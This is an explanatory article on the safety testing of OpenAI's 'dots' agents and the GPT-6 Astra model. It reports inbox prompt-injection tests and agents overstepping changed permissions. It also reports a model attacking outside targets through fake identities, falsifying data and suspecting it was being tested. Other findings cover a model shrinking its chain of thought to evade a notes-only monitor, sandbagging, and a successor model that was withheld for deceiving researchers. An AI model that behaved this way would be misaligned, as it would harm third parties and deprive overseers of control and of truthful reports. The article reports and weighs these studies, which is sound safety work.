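### Tests of dots themselves

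On launch day, OpenAI added an appendix about dots to the system card, including tests of attacks on a dot's inbox. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks written by another AI. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. At the 0.5% success rate that attackers had against Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest, about 83 would have succeeded. In a second test, the attacking AI kept rewriting an email in response to what the dot did, and it failed in all 2,638 attempts.

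These results are much better than those for ChatGPT agent in 2025, but they don't rule out successful attacks. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. Gray Swan, an outside security company, tried 1,810 known attacks on GPT-6 Astra, though not on dots. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

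OpenAI judged dots ready to launch because the remaining attacks it knew of usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several apps. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards, and the company's leaders made the final decision.

The appendix also covers failures that happen without an attacker. Dots have a time budget that guides how long they work, so OpenAI reran several alignment tests with simulated budgets from four minutes to a year. The results barely changed. In a harder version of the office tests, dots failed severely 0.84% of the time.

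Another test changed the situation during a job, for example by withdrawing a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permissions explicitly changed. The permission results are encouraging because Trail of Bits had warned about agents that keep their access after the user withdraws it, but 17 cases is a small sample.

The most worrying result comes from a test with a series of related tasks. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to infer the changes from records and earlier decisions. It overstepped in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of these failures was severe. Typically the dot carried information from one task into an unrelated one, or edited a shared document. For example, a dot that has just paid a soloist might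 mention the fee in the choir's newsletter.

A dot that works every day will soon have done far more than ten tasks. The test doesn't show whether the rate keeps rising, but it gives users a reason to state the limits of each new job, even those that seem obvious.

### What outside evaluators found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on very hard simulated hacking challenges. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the challenge. For instance, it invented identities to deceive software developers and offered them malicious code. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

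Clearer instructions prevented nearly all of these failures. Writing "don't contact the hall without asking me" is much safer than assuming the dot will check first.

GPT-6 Astra asked for permission before such actions in 81% of cases. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its reasoning sometimes identified them as automated. A dot that did the same might treat an out-of-office reply as permission.

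The institute warns that GPT-6 Astra often suspected the challenges were simulated, so it might behave differently in a real network. This suspicion also makes good results harder to trust. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in 50.6% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of bad behavior are weak evidence for or against the model's alignment.

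OpenAI partly addressed this in the simulation with Codex tasks by leaving out every case in which either model mentioned being tested. GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, this doesn't exclude cases in which a model suspected a test but didn't write that down. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for using just three evaluations to compare how often the two models reasoned about their graders and monitors. Another essay there, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that some of the improved behavior may be a warning sign.

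### Monitoring that can pause a conversation

Auto-review checks an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI has adapted auto-review for dots and found it slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorized an action. A second system, the misalignment monitor, works alongside the agent and looks for signs that the agent is going beyond its instructions.

The monitor reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Suppose you ask a dot to tidy your choir's mailing list, and it starts deleting everyone who missed the last concert. If the monitor classifies this as serious, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, you then see an explanation and the agent's actions, and decide whether the agent should continue.

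The agent doesn't wait for the monitor, so it may delete some contacts before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can also miss a problem completely.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also wrongly stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A dot that stops at 2 a.m. could sit idle for most of the night if it has to wait for its user.

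The monitor relies partly on the model's chain of thought, which GPT-6 Astra can control better than earlier models could. OpenAI tested this by giving models odd instructions for their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or thinking about something else. When the chain of thought was of medium length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. The UK institute found a similar gap in its own test, 93% against 48%.

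In another experiment, OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading only its notes. The model wrote much less, and in some successful attacks it wrote nothing. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. OpenAI's actual monitor sees both notes and actions, so it should catch most actions that do obvious damage.

Poor work is harder to catch than unwanted actions. A user will soon find out if a dot sends 300 unwanted emails, but may never know if it compares only two of the ten available insurance policies and reports that it checked them all. When a model deliberately does worse than it could, this is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI writes that it would probably be unable to catch sandbagging reliably if GPT-6 Astra tried to hide it. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI,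 as "very worried" that the model already sandbags on safety work.

### What the "Critical" rating means

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them
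- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when it has only a general goal.

The rating describes what the model can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also applies it to dots because they use the same model.

OpenAI plans for the danger that a criminal could use the model for an attack, and for the danger that the model could cause harm without anyone asking it to. The second has already happened with other OpenAI models. In what the company calls the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a hacking test broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to improve security. It says GPT-6 Astra wasn't involved, and the planted target in Astra's tests was a response to the incident.

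The abilities behind this rating make it more serious when an always-on agent misunderstands a request. A dot has its own computer, an internet connection and plenty of time, and often nobody is watching it. Suppose a shop owner asks one to find out why a supplier's website rejects their orders. A weak model that oversteps will send too many emails, but a model with these abilities could, in principle, break into the supplier's system to look for the answer.

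OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests. It also limits the model's most advanced security abilities to approved users and blocks some requests with separate software. In a test of high-risk activity, the software stopped 87.5% of cases in dots and 85% in the comparison setup. Dots are therefore about as well protected as OpenAI's other products that use this model. The model's refusals and the misalignment monitor have to stop the dangerous requests that the software misses.

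### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, the day before dots came out, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and expected it to be a big improvement, particularly on tasks done without human help.

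Altman didn't mention these concerns in his speech at the launch of dots. When he took questions, he said OpenAI was investing more in the safety, security and monitoring of agents, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that day.

The decision can be read as a sign that the safeguards worked. Researchers raised concerns, and OpenAI gave up a stronger model just before its biggest event of the year, when a delay was most embarrassing. Dots launched with an older model that had been in use for almost four weeks and had done much better than its predecessor in tests.

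The less favorable reading is that OpenAI launched an agent for unsupervised work while its next model was failing to follow instructions, stay within its task and tell the truth, which are the things such an agent most needs to do. OpenAI had credited GPT-6 Astra's good results to improvements throughout its training. If the next version could lose those qualities within weeks, the improvements may be fragile.

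A bad successor doesn't make GPT-6 Astra unsafe, and launching dots with Astra, which had passed, was better than waiting for a model that hadn't. But users of dots will get new models over time, and in September they relied on OpenAI's own judgment to protect them from a bad one. On the day of the launch, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that promises an independent auditor for each company's internal controls. An auditor could help, provided the company can't ignore its findings.

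### The model behind dots in December

It is not publicly clear which model dots use now. OpenAI's release notes for September 29 name GPT-6 Astra, and later notes list no model change for dots through the end of October.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for ChatGPT Work, Codex and outside developers. Dots can hand jobs to Work and Codex, so parts of a dot's work may already run on Astra even if the dot itself doesn't.

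Dots may have moved to GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI gave dots to Plus subscribers in December, Samir Ahmed said more efficient models had made this possible, but he didn't name them. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a test of professional work, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. Those figures fit Ahmed's explanation.

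Which model dots use matters because the appendix's results for them come from GPT-6 Astra. If dots still use that model, the results apply, but so do the doubts raised by its frequent suspicion that it is being tested. If they use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would need to repeat the tests, especially the one with a long series of tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", so the company is still examining deceptive behavior in its newer models. But a model's general results can't replace a test inside a dot, with its memory, time budget and connected apps. OpenAI could end the uncertainty by showing the model's name in each dot's profile and publishing new results whenever the model changes.
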